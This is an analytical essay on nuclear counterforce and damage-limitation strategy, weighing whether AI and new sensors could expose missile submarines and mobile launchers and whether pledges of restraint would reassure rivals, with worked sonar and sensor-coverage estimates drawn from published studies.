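The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) summarizes research by the political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College, who think that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. Concrete protects missiles less than it did because weapons have become more accurate. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance. Hiding missiles also protects them less, because satellites, drones and ground sensors collect more data and computers process it faster. Lieber and Press therefore warn that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be destabilizing, since they leave an attacker with fewer targets.

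Lieber and Press argue that the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons could set off arms races, but could also discourage an enemy from starting or escalating a war, and protect Americans and their allies if war came. They doubt that restraint would achieve much, because the United States will keep improving its satellites, precise weapons and anti-submarine forces for ordinary wars, and rivals will react to those whatever Washington says about nuclear targets. They conclude that restraint "may limit options without yielding much benefit".

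In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, than most experts believed. Their history covers early spy flights, listening arrays on the seabed, towed sonar and satellites that intercept radio signals. Much of the record is secret, and Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expects opponents to object to how often Long and Green write "likely" and "could have". Winter-Levy concludes more cautiously from the same history that the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal. The two accounts are compatible, because a navy can follow many submarines at sea while thousands of warheads elsewhere remain out of reach.

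Supporters of damage limitation, as Winter-Levy describes them, see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. Green and Long argue in *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017), an exchange with critics, that the ability to limit damage also helps a government before any war starts. They treat a nuclear crisis as a competition in taking risks. If a government values what is in dispute at 1 and expects to lose 100 in an all-out war, it should accept at most a 1% risk of that war. If it can halve its losses, it can accept a 2% risk, and a rival that knows this is more likely to back down.

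A government that can halve the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war can accept twice the risk of one. If it does, it gains bargaining power, but its expected loss is the same as before. *Counterforce Revisited* (Glaser and Fetter, 2005) accepts that planning for damage limitation against a small arsenal might be worthwhile under narrow conditions. It warns against using damage limitation to support a more assertive foreign policy, because that would make nuclear war more likely.

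The United States also has to reassure Japan and the other allies it has promised to defend, if necessary with nuclear weapons, because they may doubt that it would risk its own cities for them. Talmadge (2019) reports that Washington has long resisted acknowledging that it and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. Talmadge thinks Washington mainly worries that a Chinese arsenal better able to survive an attack would leave the United States less able to limit damage in a nuclear war. Pacific Forum (2025) suggests that, unless Washington spends far more on conventional weapons, it must reassure its Asian allies by either improving its ability to limit damage or deploying shorter-range nuclear weapons.

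Glaser and Fetter (2016) reply that American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, can deter a large Chinese attack without damage limitation. That judgment is ten years old, and Pacific Forum describes China's conventional modernization as rapid.

Hunting can also force a rival to divert resources to defence. The US Navy's 1986 Maritime Strategy threatened Soviet missile submarines in their home waters. Tritten (1988), in *Withholding & Attacking SSBNS*, argued that this also helped NATO because Soviet ships busy defending those waters could not attack allied supply routes. A believable pledge would free a rival's escorts for other missions.

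### How many surviving warheads would undo the benefit?

In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, defined "assured destruction" as killing 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. American analysts calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough. Glaser and Fetter point out that such estimates counted mainly blast and left out fire. According to later estimates that included fire, killing a fifth of the population would take 70 warheads in the Soviet Union and 40 in the United States.

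China's newer long-range missiles carry smaller warheads, of 200 to 300 kilotons. By the usual rule for blast, a 250-kiloton warhead destroys about 40% of the area that a one-megaton warhead does, so about 100 of them would match the 40 one-megaton warheads. Fire damage grows more nearly in proportion to explosive power, so matching it would take about 160. If 100 to 160 Chinese warheads got through, they could kill roughly one American in five.

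A government might consider far smaller losses unbearable. The table shows the share of warheads aimed at an attacker that it would have to destroy or intercept to keep the number that got through below each of three limits.

| Warheads that could hit the attacker | At most 100 get through | At most 20 | At most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| 600 | 83% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 1,500 | 93% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

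When Glaser and Fetter wrote, China had about 45 missiles that could reach major American cities, and they thought the United States could easily halve the damage from a Chinese attack. China now has about 620 warheads, although some cannot reach the United States. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 warheads by 2035.

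Hunting submarines would do little by itself to limit damage from an arsenal like China's or Russia's. Sinking every Chinese missile submarine would leave China with 548 warheads, and destroying all of Russia's submarine warheads would leave Russia with about 1,090 deployed warheads. The attacker would also have to hit mobile launchers and silos, and silos are hard to destroy even when their locations are known. If each warhead had a 90% chance of success, firing one at each of China's 350 new silos would leave about 35 intact. Firing a second at each would leave three or four, if the misses were independent, but would use 700 of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed. China could also launch its silo-based missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads arrived.

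An attack would look more promising while most of China's warheads were still in storage, but the attacker would then have to strike in peacetime. In the crises that Green and Long have in mind, China would have time to load its warheads onto missiles.

Missile defence makes a disarming strike easier because it has to stop only the warheads that survive the attack. If an attacker destroys 90% of 600 warheads, 60 remain, and a defence that stops 80% of those lets 12 through. To keep the number below 20, the attacker would have to destroy about 83% of the arsenal with that defence, compared with about 97% without it. Hunting for submarines and launchers and building missile defences make each other more useful, so a rival has reason to treat either as part of a plan to disarm it. In *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm*, Eliason and Lynch warn that merely trying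 to build Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration wants over the whole United States, could threaten China's and Russia's hopes of a secure second strike. They expect a very expensive arms race to follow unless the three countries agree on arms control.

Assuming that defences would stop 80% of warheads is probably too generous. Lalwani expects American defences to do well against a lone missile and much worse against a barrage. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Suppose each of the 60 surviving warheads travels with four convincing decoys and the defence has 100 interceptors. It can engage only a third of the 300 objects, including about 20 warheads. If it stops 80% of those, about 44 of the 60 warheads still get through. A Belfer Center brief summarising Glaser and Fetter's argument adds that China could attack the radars that track its missiles. Winter-Levy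 says Washington is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing.

Glaser and Fetter conclude that the United States should give up damage limitation against China, because the benefit is small and pursuing it makes accidental, unauthorized and early nuclear use more likely. Green and Long find a contradiction in this argument. Glaser and Fetter say that the threat of limited American nuclear strikes already deters China from using a few weapons first, yet they also fear that China would use its weapons early to avoid losing them. But both can be true, because the threat of retaliation may deter a government that expects to keep its arsenal but not one that expects to lose it within hours.

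In an article for the US Air Force's Air University, Boyd argues that American leaders are inconsistent because they describe a single terrorist nuclear bomb as intolerable, yet keep forces suited to a first strike that could bring far worse retaliation.

The arms-race argument is harder to settle. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) points out that Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization. This makes it less likely that American restraint would stop them, though they could have been reacting to older American sensors and missile defences. Lieber and Press suggested in 2023 that the United States might avoid a new arms competition by rethinking its targeting, including its ban on deliberately aiming at civilians. Supporters of a pledge would object to that alternative on moral grounds.

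### A promise that nobody can rely on

A government that promised not to hunt for submarines and mobile launchers could keep its satellites, recordings and software, and resume the hunt overnight. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) distinguishes substantive arms control proposals, which address a specific security problem and involve defence officials, from "performative" ones, which are meant to score points or cast blame. Albertson complains of statements that governments quickly ignored or broke, such as the January 2022 statement by five nuclear powers on preventing nuclear war. Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine the following month and made nuclear threats.

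Albertson also argues that Russia and China do not share the American interest in reducing risks, because they find risk useful. Albertson would prefer a treaty with Russia that provides for inspections and data exchanges. A one-sided pledge would provide neither, and it would give away something the United States might have traded.

Green and Long expect China to disregard such promises. Many of the sensors needed for damage limitation are also needed for other purposes, so the United States would buy them anyway and China would assume the worst. They cite THAAD, an American defence against shorter-range missiles, which Beijing took as a sign of bad intentions even though it posed no threat to China's long-range nuclear missiles.

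A rival may not distinguish between a government and its companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. These writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A pledge that covered only the armed forces might therefore reassure China very little if American companies still sold software that could pick out launchers in satellite images.

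Supporters accept that words alone will not convince a frightened rival. But Patell and Guest think that consistent statements by officials over time count as weak evidence, and that a promise a rival only partly believes can be enough to prevent a war. Albertson concedes that a political statement can be substantive, citing the presidential initiatives of 1991 and 1992, under which the United States withdrew many short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

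A pledge that is easy to reverse is also less risky to try. A War on the Rocks article recommends that the United States put less emphasis on damage limitation and seek arms control with Russia and China, while preparing for the possibility that neither reciprocates. Such flexibility does more to reassure a country that fears being trapped by its own promise than a rival that fears the promise will not last.

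### Protecting one's own weapons instead

Critics who distrust promises often prefer that each state protect its own weapons with quieter submarines, decoys, dispersal and larger numbers. A state can do this without trusting anyone, and China already does. According to the Arms Control Association, China blames American forces for threatening stability in its November 2025 white paper, and says it is responding by improving early warning, rapid response and its nuclear forces' ability to survive.

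These measures differ greatly in value. If a hunter has an independent 90% chance of finding each submarine, a navy needs 22 at sea to have a 90% chance that at least one escapes. If quieter machinery cuts the hunter's chance to 50%, the navy needs only four. A navy that keeps one boat in four at sea, as Britain does, would need a fleet of 88 submarines in the first case and 16 in the second. Making submarines quieter therefore achieves much more than building more noisy ones, but it takes engineering that poorer states may not have.

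A state can hide mobile launchers more cheaply by using decoys. If it has 50 launchers and 200 convincing dummies, an attacker must deal with 250 vehicles. Green and Long reply that militaries routinely learn to identify decoys, for example by adding sensors that detect subtle differences from real launchers. They also expect launchers to become easier to find as a war goes on, because crews must refuel, rest and talk to headquarters.

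Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep their weapons safe and weaker ones to struggle to do so. The weaker countries may turn to cheaper, more dangerous methods. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes several, including delegated launch authority and "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A weak state could even threaten to damage the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile in place.

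Green and Long doubt that authoritarian governments would delegate launch authority, because such governments fear losing control of their weapons. Soviet civilian leaders hated the idea, and their procedures required at least three members of the high command to authorize a launch. A poor state with the same fear might have to accept a vulnerable force.

Richer states would also have to spend more. Gottemoeller notes that Britain and France have kept small arsenals because they were confident they could retaliate. If they lost that confidence, they might decide they needed many more warheads. A state can join a pledge and still protect itself, but no state is likely to neglect its own defences because a rival has made a promise.

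### Where the two sides disagree

How much damage a country could bear is, as Winter-Levy says, a political question and not a technical one. Most of the rest of the dispute depends on facts:

- Can AI find quiet submarines in the open ocean, or combine enough weak clues to follow a whole fleet?
- Can it keep track of mobile launchers despite netting, tunnels, dummies and attacks on satellites?
- When a rival has hunted a state's missile submarines, has the state stayed calm, as Brooks expected, or changed its forces in ways that made war more dangerous?
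- Have earlier promises of restraint changed what rivals believed or built?
- Could a military stop hunting nuclear weapons and still find the attack submarines and conventional missile launchers that it needs to find in an ordinary war?
- If a state did hold back, could anyone else tell?

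## Can AI find submarines at sea?

According to the most recent studies, AI is likely to make sonar somewhat better but unlikely to expose whole fleets of missile submarines in the next two decades. Other researchers think the oceans will become "transparent", meaning that sensors could pick out any large object in the water, and one of them expects this as early as the 2030s. Much of the disagreement is about how far away a sensor can detect a quiet submarine, which determines how many sensors a hunter needs.

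### How far sonar can hear

Passive sonar consists of underwater microphones, or hydrophones, and a computer that searches their recordings for the sound of a submarine's machinery or propeller. Engineers estimate its range with the sonar equation, which appears in textbooks such as Robert Urick's *Principles of Underwater Sound*:

signal excess = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Every term is in decibels. Adding 10 decibels multiplies a sound's power by ten, and adding 6 multiplies it by about four.

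- Source level (SL) is the loudness of the submarine, by convention at a distance of one metre.
- Transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones.
- Noise level (NL) is the background sound from ships, waves and animals.
- Array gain (AG) is the improvement from combining many hydrophones to listen in one direction and suppress noise from the others.
- Detection threshold (DT) is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports a contact. A lower threshold catches fainter submarines but produces more false alarms.

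When the signal excess is zero, the system usually has a 50% chance of detecting the submarine. Stefanick says a Chinese source from the early 2000s gave a source level of 120 decibels for China's Type 094 missile submarine. If the noise level is 75 decibels, the array gain 20 and the threshold 5, the sonar can hear the submarine until transmission loss reaches 60 decibels (120 − 75 + 20 − 5), where the signal excess is zero.

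That distance depends on the water. In deep water, sound first spreads in every direction, like the surface of a growing sphere, and loses 20 × log₁₀(*r*) decibels by a distance of *r* metres, or 60 decibels by 1 kilometre. In shallow water, the surface and the seabed trap the sound, which then spreads like the side of a growing cylinder and weakens more slowly. If the water is 100 metres deep, the sound loses about 40 decibels in the first 100 metres and only another 20 by 10 kilometres.

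Suppose AI improves the processing by 6 decibels. The sonar can then tolerate a loss of 66 decibels, so its range doubles to 2 kilometres in the deep-water case and roughly quadruples to 40 kilometres in the shallow one. To get the same 6 decibels from hardware, a navy would need about four times as many hydrophones, even if the noise came equally from all directions. The actual increase in range in shallow water would be smaller, because the seabed and the water also absorb sound.

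The submarine's owner can cancel this gain by making the boat 6 decibels quieter, and shipping noise can cancel it too. Stefanick reports that noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade. At that rate, a hunter who gained 6 decibels from better software over ten years would be 4 decibels worse off. Its detection range would shrink by 37% if sound spreads spherically and by 60% if it spreads cylindrically.

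Natural variation can matter more than either. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, background noise differs by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. East of Hainan Island, a small change in direction can alter transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. With spherical spreading, a difference of 20 decibels changes the detection range tenfold.

The ranges below come from a 2021 Chinese study that Stefanick cites. It examined how well American systems could detect Chinese submarines by sound near the Miyako Strait. The strait, about 250 kilometres wide, is the main passage from the East China Sea to the Philippine Sea.

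| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The figures for slow submarines matter most, because a missile submarine on patrol has no reason to hurry.

Climate change will alter these ranges as well. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming affects underwater sound and what this means for submarine warfare. Sound travels about 3 or 4 metres per second faster for each extra degree, and it bends towards colder water, where it travels more slowly. If the surface warms faster than the depths, more sound bends downwards, which can create "shadow zones" where a hydrophone near the surface can't detect a submarine. The effect depends on the depth and layering of each sea, so warming could make submarines easier to find in some places and harder in others.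 Software trained on old recordings may also work less well as the ocean changes.

### Covering an ocean

A sensor that can detect a submarine 10 kilometres away in every direction covers about 314 square kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take a minimum of about 38,500 such sensors, because their circles must overlap to avoid leaving gaps. American missile submarines can use several times that much ocean.

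The number of sensors needed falls with the square of their range, so even modest gains in processing matter. If a 6-decibel gain doubled the range to 20 kilometres, the number needed would fall from 31,800 to about 8,000. If the same gain quadrupled the range, the hunter would need only about 2,000. But if the submarine were so slow and quiet that the sensors could hear it only within 3 kilometres, the hunter would need more than 350,000.

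Instead of covering the whole ocean at once, a hunter could guard the straits that submarines pass through, follow each boat from its port, or move fewer sensors around. Each approach saves money, but a submarine that slips past the barrier or shakes off its pursuer can escape for good.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning could help at every step of the hunt, but much more at some steps than at others. In the search, a model trained on how submarines move and avoid detection could predict where to look. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, expects this to change submarine hunting the way forecasting changed meteorology. But a submarine captain, unlike the weather, can deliberately become harder to predict by choosing a course at random.

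Stefanick finds that published neural networks still get worse at detection as the signal fades. The most successful systems combine neural networks with conventional signal processing and a physical model of the ocean.

AI probably helps most with classification, provided it has enough recordings to train on. For localization, it can estimate a submarine's distance from how the water has distorted its sound, if it has data on local conditions. In tracking, it can test far more ways of linking contacts than a human team could. It adds least to the attack, where the main difficulty is getting a weapon to the target in time.

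The data are a bigger problem than the algorithms. Image-recognition systems learned from millions of labelled photographs, but a navy may have only a few recordings of a rival's quietest submarine at patrol speed, and may not know for certain which boat made them. Each recording also captures the noise of one place in one season. Simulated sounds can fill some gaps, but they depend on what the programmers already know about the target. Stefanick found no comprehensive study of how well AI detects submarines when the noise and the water change.

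The defender has much better data. It can record its own submarines whenever it likes, and fixed sensors near its coast can monitor the same water for years, which makes an intruder easier to notice. The defender can also use recordings of its submarines in decoys. Stefanick thinks AI-generated sound would improve decoys only modestly, since playing back a recording of a real submarine already works.

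Stefanick's assessment dates from early 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. Newer systems may learn from fewer examples and make better use of the physics, though they still depend on what the hydrophone recorded.

### Other ways to find a submarine

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the sound has to travel both ways. With spherical spreading, the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance makes it 16 times weaker. A 6-decibel gain, which would double the range of passive sonar, extends the range of active sonar by only about 41%. The submarine hears the pulse after a one-way trip, so it can detect the hunter from much further away than the hunter can detect it. Stefanick reports typical ranges of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one type of active sonar in the Yellow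 Sea. Separating the receivers from the transmitter keeps the receivers hidden, but the pulse still alerts the submarine.

The magnetic disturbance around a steel hull weakens with the cube of the distance, and sensors can normally detect it at about 1 kilometre. Some researchers claim that new quantum sensors could detect it at 6 kilometres, where it is 216 times weaker. Stupples thinks that such sensors could in theory detect a hull tens of kilometres away. At 20 kilometres, the signal would be 8,000 times weaker than at 1 kilometre, and natural variations in the magnetic field would easily hide it. A more sensitive sensor could also mistake a small magnetic decoy nearby for a large submarine far away. Electric fields fade even faster and are lost in the background within tens of metres.

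Satellite radar can't detect a deep submarine directly, but it can be used to search for the ripples and currents that the submarine's wake causes at the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked hard on this from the 1970s onwards. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, a radar image could reveal a wake under the right conditions, but the chance dropped sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. No public evidence shows that a satellite can reliably detect them without many false alarms.

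Lidar uses a laser to detect objects below the sea surface, but it does not work through cloud, which covers between half and four fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts, firing 2,000 pulses a second, to hit a submarine three times in one pass. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres wide, the satellite would have to scan continuously for about four and a half years to cover 10 million square kilometres once. Wider or multiple beams would shorten the time but need more power.

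Fibre-optic cables already cross the seabed, and Stupples suggests they could serve as enormous hydrophones. In distributed acoustic sensing, a laser sends pulses down the fibre, and an instrument measures how passing sound waves change the small amount of light scattered back. Range is limited because ordinary fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so light returning from 100 kilometres away is 10,000 times weaker than it would be without that loss. The amplifiers on long cables also usually block the returning light. Even if a 6,000-kilometre cable could detect submarines within 10 kilometres on either side, it would cover only 120,000 square kilometres, or just over 1% of a 10-million-square-kilometre patrol area. It could detect a submarine crossing that strip but not show where it went next.

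Underwater drones could carry many of these sensors towards the submarine. Their main limit is energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power system. The drone could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or about 2,780 at half that speed. At the slower speed it would run out of energy in 12 days, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. A bigger battery needs a bigger drone, which takes more energy to move and makes more noise.

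Communication is an even tighter limit for drones that follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call a replacement up to 10 kilometres away, a generous range for a message the submarine must not overhear. Since nobody knows where the submarine will go, replacements would have to wait on a grid across the whole patrol area. A patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones on the grid, plus many more in repair or in transit. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number on the grid.

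Progress with large drones has also been slow. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that the American Orca drone is about five years late. O'Connor interviewed Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, who still expects fleets of drones to make the seabed more transparent over time.

### The sceptics

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the main technologies that people expect to expose missile submarines: quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar signals improves detection. He calls that improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Under the sonar equation, a few extra decibels increase the detection range, but the hunter still has to search millions of square kilometres and the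 submarine can become quieter.

Bruce Jones and David Victor also conclude, in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent for now. They argue against the idea of an underwater "kill web", a network in which sensors and weapons pass targets to one another automatically. Such networks work on land because radio is fast and carries a lot of data, but seawater blocks most radio. A message sent by sound takes nearly seven seconds to travel 10 kilometres and can reveal the sender. According to a news summary, *Brookings Report Questions AI's Undersea Edge, Warns of German Political Shift* (2026), Jones and Victor therefore expect stealth to matter more than connectivity.

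Stefanick argues that new technology will help the defender more than the hunter. He uses search theory to work through the stages of a hunt, then compares what each side could do with the same equipment. In defended waters, the defender is also searching for the hunter. If *h* is the daily chance that the hunter finds the missile submarine, and *d* is the daily chance that the defender finds the hunter, the probability that the defender succeeds first is roughly *d* / (*d* + *h*).

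In Stefanick's example of a search for Russian or Chinese boats, a pair of attack submarines needs about 63 days to sweep its area, so *h* is about 1/63. If the defender's sensors would take 21 days on average to find the hunters, *d* is 1/21 and the defender has a 75% chance of finding them before they find their target. Tripling the number of sensors would raise that to 90%. A hunter that finds its target first is still at risk, because the missile submarine can lead it past friendly sensors.

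The defender also has shorter supply lines. It can run power and data cables from the shore, recharge drones nearby, and use loud active sonar without needing to stay hidden. The hunter has to bring everything from far away and keep it hidden. Russia is developing a drone called Surrogat to imitate a submarine and draw hunters away. Its advertised range is about 1,400 kilometres, but outsiders can't tell how well it works.

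This argument is strongest for Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines close to home. The United States relies instead on the size of the ocean, and Stefanick estimates that searching American patrol areas would take about ten times as long. Neither point is as reassuring for a navy with only one boat at sea, since a hunter that follows that boat from its port does not have to search for it.

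The agreement among these studies is impressive, but the studies are not fully independent. Stefanick and Jones work at the same Brookings research centre, and Stefanick thanks Jones for his advice. The studies also rely on public information, so a secret breakthrough in sensing would not appear in them. But a breakthrough in one sensor would still leave the hunter with the problems of coverage and communication. Stefanick also thinks a rival would see an ocean-wide network while it was being built.

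### The case for transparent oceans

The most systematic opposing forecast is *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University (2020). They asked whether science and technology would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. They chose that date because the next generation of missile submarines will enter service from the 2030s and still be at sea then.

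The researchers first listed developments that could affect the answer, such as better underwater communication, better drones and the ability to combine many sensors into a dense network. They gave each development equal starting odds of success and failure, then judged how strongly one development affects another. For example, they judged it "likely", or about 75% probable, that success in underwater communication would lead to drones good enough for a dense sensor network. They added evidence, rated how much they trusted it, and combined everything using software called Intelfuze, which uses "subjective logic", a form of probability that also records how uncertain each judgement is.

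Bradbury and colleagues concluded that the oceans are at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. Better stealth would only lower the odds from "very likely" to "likely". Western submarines became quieter by some orders of magnitude during the Cold War, but Bradbury and colleagues do not expect progress on that scale again, partly because submarines will have to hide from many kinds of sensor, not just sonar.

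The model is good at showing how the researchers' beliefs fit together, but it can't show that those beliefs are right. Williams (2020), one of the researchers, writes in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* that the model is "inherently subjective" and that new evidence may change its answer. The model also isn't based on a calculation of how many sensors a particular ocean would need. If the researchers were too optimistic about underwater communication, the model would also overstate the likelihood of drones and sensor networks.

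Stupples expects the oceans to become transparent much sooner. He thinks that by the 2030s satellites could flag anomalies for drones to investigate, seabed cables could pick up sounds, and AI could combine the results. A sound too weak to reveal much by itself might be strong evidence of a submarine if there were also a magnetic disturbance and a surface ripple in the same place. He points to the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that has followed a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human help.

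The best reason to doubt the sceptics is that a submarine that can evade each type of sensor separately may not evade them all in combination. But each sensor has to be close enough to detect something. If a hydrophone has a range of 10 kilometres and a magnetic sensor has a range of 1, both will detect the same submarine only in the small area where their ranges overlap. Sea Hunter shows that a machine can follow a submarine once it has been found, but following is easier than finding. A surface ship like it would also be an easy target in a rival's home waters. Stupples himself calls the full vision technically ambitious.

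Some of the forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Stefanick's main forecast covers the 20 years to about 2045, while the Australian study covers the decade after that. The Hoover Institution takes a position in between. It suggests that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, but also that the contest between hiding and finding submarines will continue for decades. Only Stupples's date clearly conflicts with Stefanick's forecast, though Sanchez's longer forecast fits poorly with the Australian one.

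### China's "Transparent Ocean"

One Chinese research programme appears from its name to have the same goal as Stupples. A white paper by Sullivan (2026) describes its five layers: satellites, surface platforms, instruments in the water, a grid of cables and sensors on the seabed, and an AI system called "Deep Blue Brain" that combines their data. A separate project, the "Underwater Great Wall", places hydrophones, buoys and drones around important passages in the South China Sea. Clark (2025) writes that this project sends information to naval command centres on Hainan and to military outposts on disputed reefs.

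These plans combine ordinary ocean science with military surveillance, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of each has been built. Bradbury and colleagues report that a marine laboratory in Qingdao hopes to use satellite lidar to pinpoint submarines as deep as 500 metres. That would be very difficult, because blue-green light loses about 2% of its strength per metre even in exceptionally clear water. After travelling down 500 metres and back, only about two billionths of the light would remain, before counting losses from light that scatters away from the satellite.

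The known spending also looks small for an ocean-wide network. In 2017, Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. Divided among the 31,800 sensors in the earlier example, that would be less than $10,000 each, including installation. The money could pay for useful coverage of straits and naval bases, but that coverage would mostly protect Chinese submarines, since American missile submarines have no need to go there.

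Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's ambitious approach to undersea warfare, particularly underwater drones, could increasingly challenge the US Navy, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. He expects China's efforts over the next 10 to 15 years to resemble those of the United States. But he thinks China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea technology, because it does not face the same limits on its defence industry and is more willing to use imperfect systems. Jones told O'Connor that China is also mapping the seabed of the western Pacific on a huge scale, which helps with science and submarine warfare. He was less sure about the large underwater drones China displayed at a 2025 parade, because outsiders cannot tell whether they are operational or meant to mislead.

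Some Chinese articles make a much stronger claim, that an AI-based system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Asia Times reports a critique by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They say that the articles may have had state approval, and that achieving the 5% figure would require several layers of connected active and passive sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the sounds of the target submarines. A force searching the open ocean is especially unlikely to have such a sensor network or that much data.

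A survival rate also means little unless we know how large the search area was, how many sensors it contained, and whether the submarine could slow down, use decoys or leave. A 5% chance of survival near a Chinese naval base would be almost no guide to the chances of an American missile submarine thousands of kilometres away. Even if the figure did apply there and each boat's fate was independent, at least one of ten submarines would survive about 40% of the time. Those odds would be terrible for the submarines' owner, but attacking would still be a reckless gamble.

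### What would prove the sceptics wrong?

The clearest evidence would be a sea trial in which a hunter found a modern missile submarine without knowing its location beforehand. The submarine would have to move slowly at patrol depth and use its usual decoys. The hunter would need to track it for weeks with few false alarms, then repeat the result in other seas and seasons.

If a cheap sensor could detect a quiet submarine at 100 kilometres instead of 10, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 320 sensors instead of 31,800. For passive sonar, this tenfold increase in range would require a gain of about 10 decibels if sound spreads cylindrically and 20 if it spreads spherically. The 6-decibel gain in the earlier example would not be enough in either case. Reliably detecting submarine wakes from orbit would change submarine hunting even more, because satellites already pass over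 the whole ocean.

Navies would probably keep their results on detecting submarines secret, so outsiders would have to look for signs in how navies behaved. If the United States suddenly began sending escorts with its missile submarines, or a country started laying sensors across the open ocean, that would suggest someone had found a better detection method. Neither would be proof, since a country might do the same out of fear alone.

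Faster research could bring advances in detection sooner than sceptics expect. If AI did ten years of work on signal processing in one year, a gain that Stefanick might have expected in the 2040s could arrive in the 2020s. AI might also help design better magnetic sensors or discover a way of detecting submarines that nobody has considered. But it could not change how sound spreads or how seawater absorbs light. It also could not quickly produce years of recordings of a rival's submarines, because those submarines have to go to sea and someone has to get close enough to record them.

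Cheaper manufacturing may matter more than faster research. No law of physics rules out a network of 31,800 sensors, but it would be expensive. If each sensor cost $1 million to build and install, the network would cost about $32 billion. The tenfold fall in hardware costs that Pimpale suggests would reduce that to $3.2 billion, and doubling each sensor's range would reduce it further, to $800 million. These prices are illustrative and leave out maintenance, communications and protection from sabotage, but they show how several ordinary improvements could together lower the cost more than any single breakthrough would.

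The defender would benefit from the same research, but sometimes more slowly. It could update decoys and jammers quickly, but it could install quieter machinery only during a refit or in a new submarine. A hunter that already had sensors in the water could install better software across its whole network in days. Stefanick's argument that the defender gains more is therefore more likely to hold over 20 years than over any particular two or three.

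## Can AI follow mobile launchers on land?

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines. A launcher is a large truck on a road, and radar and cameras work well through air but are nearly useless against a submerged submarine. An attacker still has to tell the launcher from other trucks, track it as it moves and hit it before it drives away. AI can help a lot with recognition and tracking, but it can't make a missile arrive much sooner. Launchers are also easier to hide again, because their owners can put up netting or build dummies within months.

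### Garrisons, forests and tunnels

Most mobile launchers stay parked in peacetime. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China both keep their mobile intercontinental missiles in garrisons and would send them out only in a crisis. The garrisons are in fixed, known locations, so an attacker who struck without warning would not have to track the launchers.

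The launchers' survival therefore depends first on how much warning their crews get. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. If the crews took five of those ten minutes to get onto the road and then drove at 40 kilometres an hour, they would be little more than 3 kilometres away when the warhead exploded. With an hour's warning, they could be almost 40 kilometres away, on any of several roads. Pimpale thinks they might get much more than an hour, because a first strike would take months to prepare and the defender would probably send its launchers out if word leaked.

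Once mobile launchers leave their bases, they depend on terrain for protection. The Soviet Union put its first mobile intercontinental missile into service in 1976. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, it planned to scatter launchers over a wide area in a crisis, often under forest that hides them even from satellites and absorbs some of the blast. An attacker would then have to use far more warheads.

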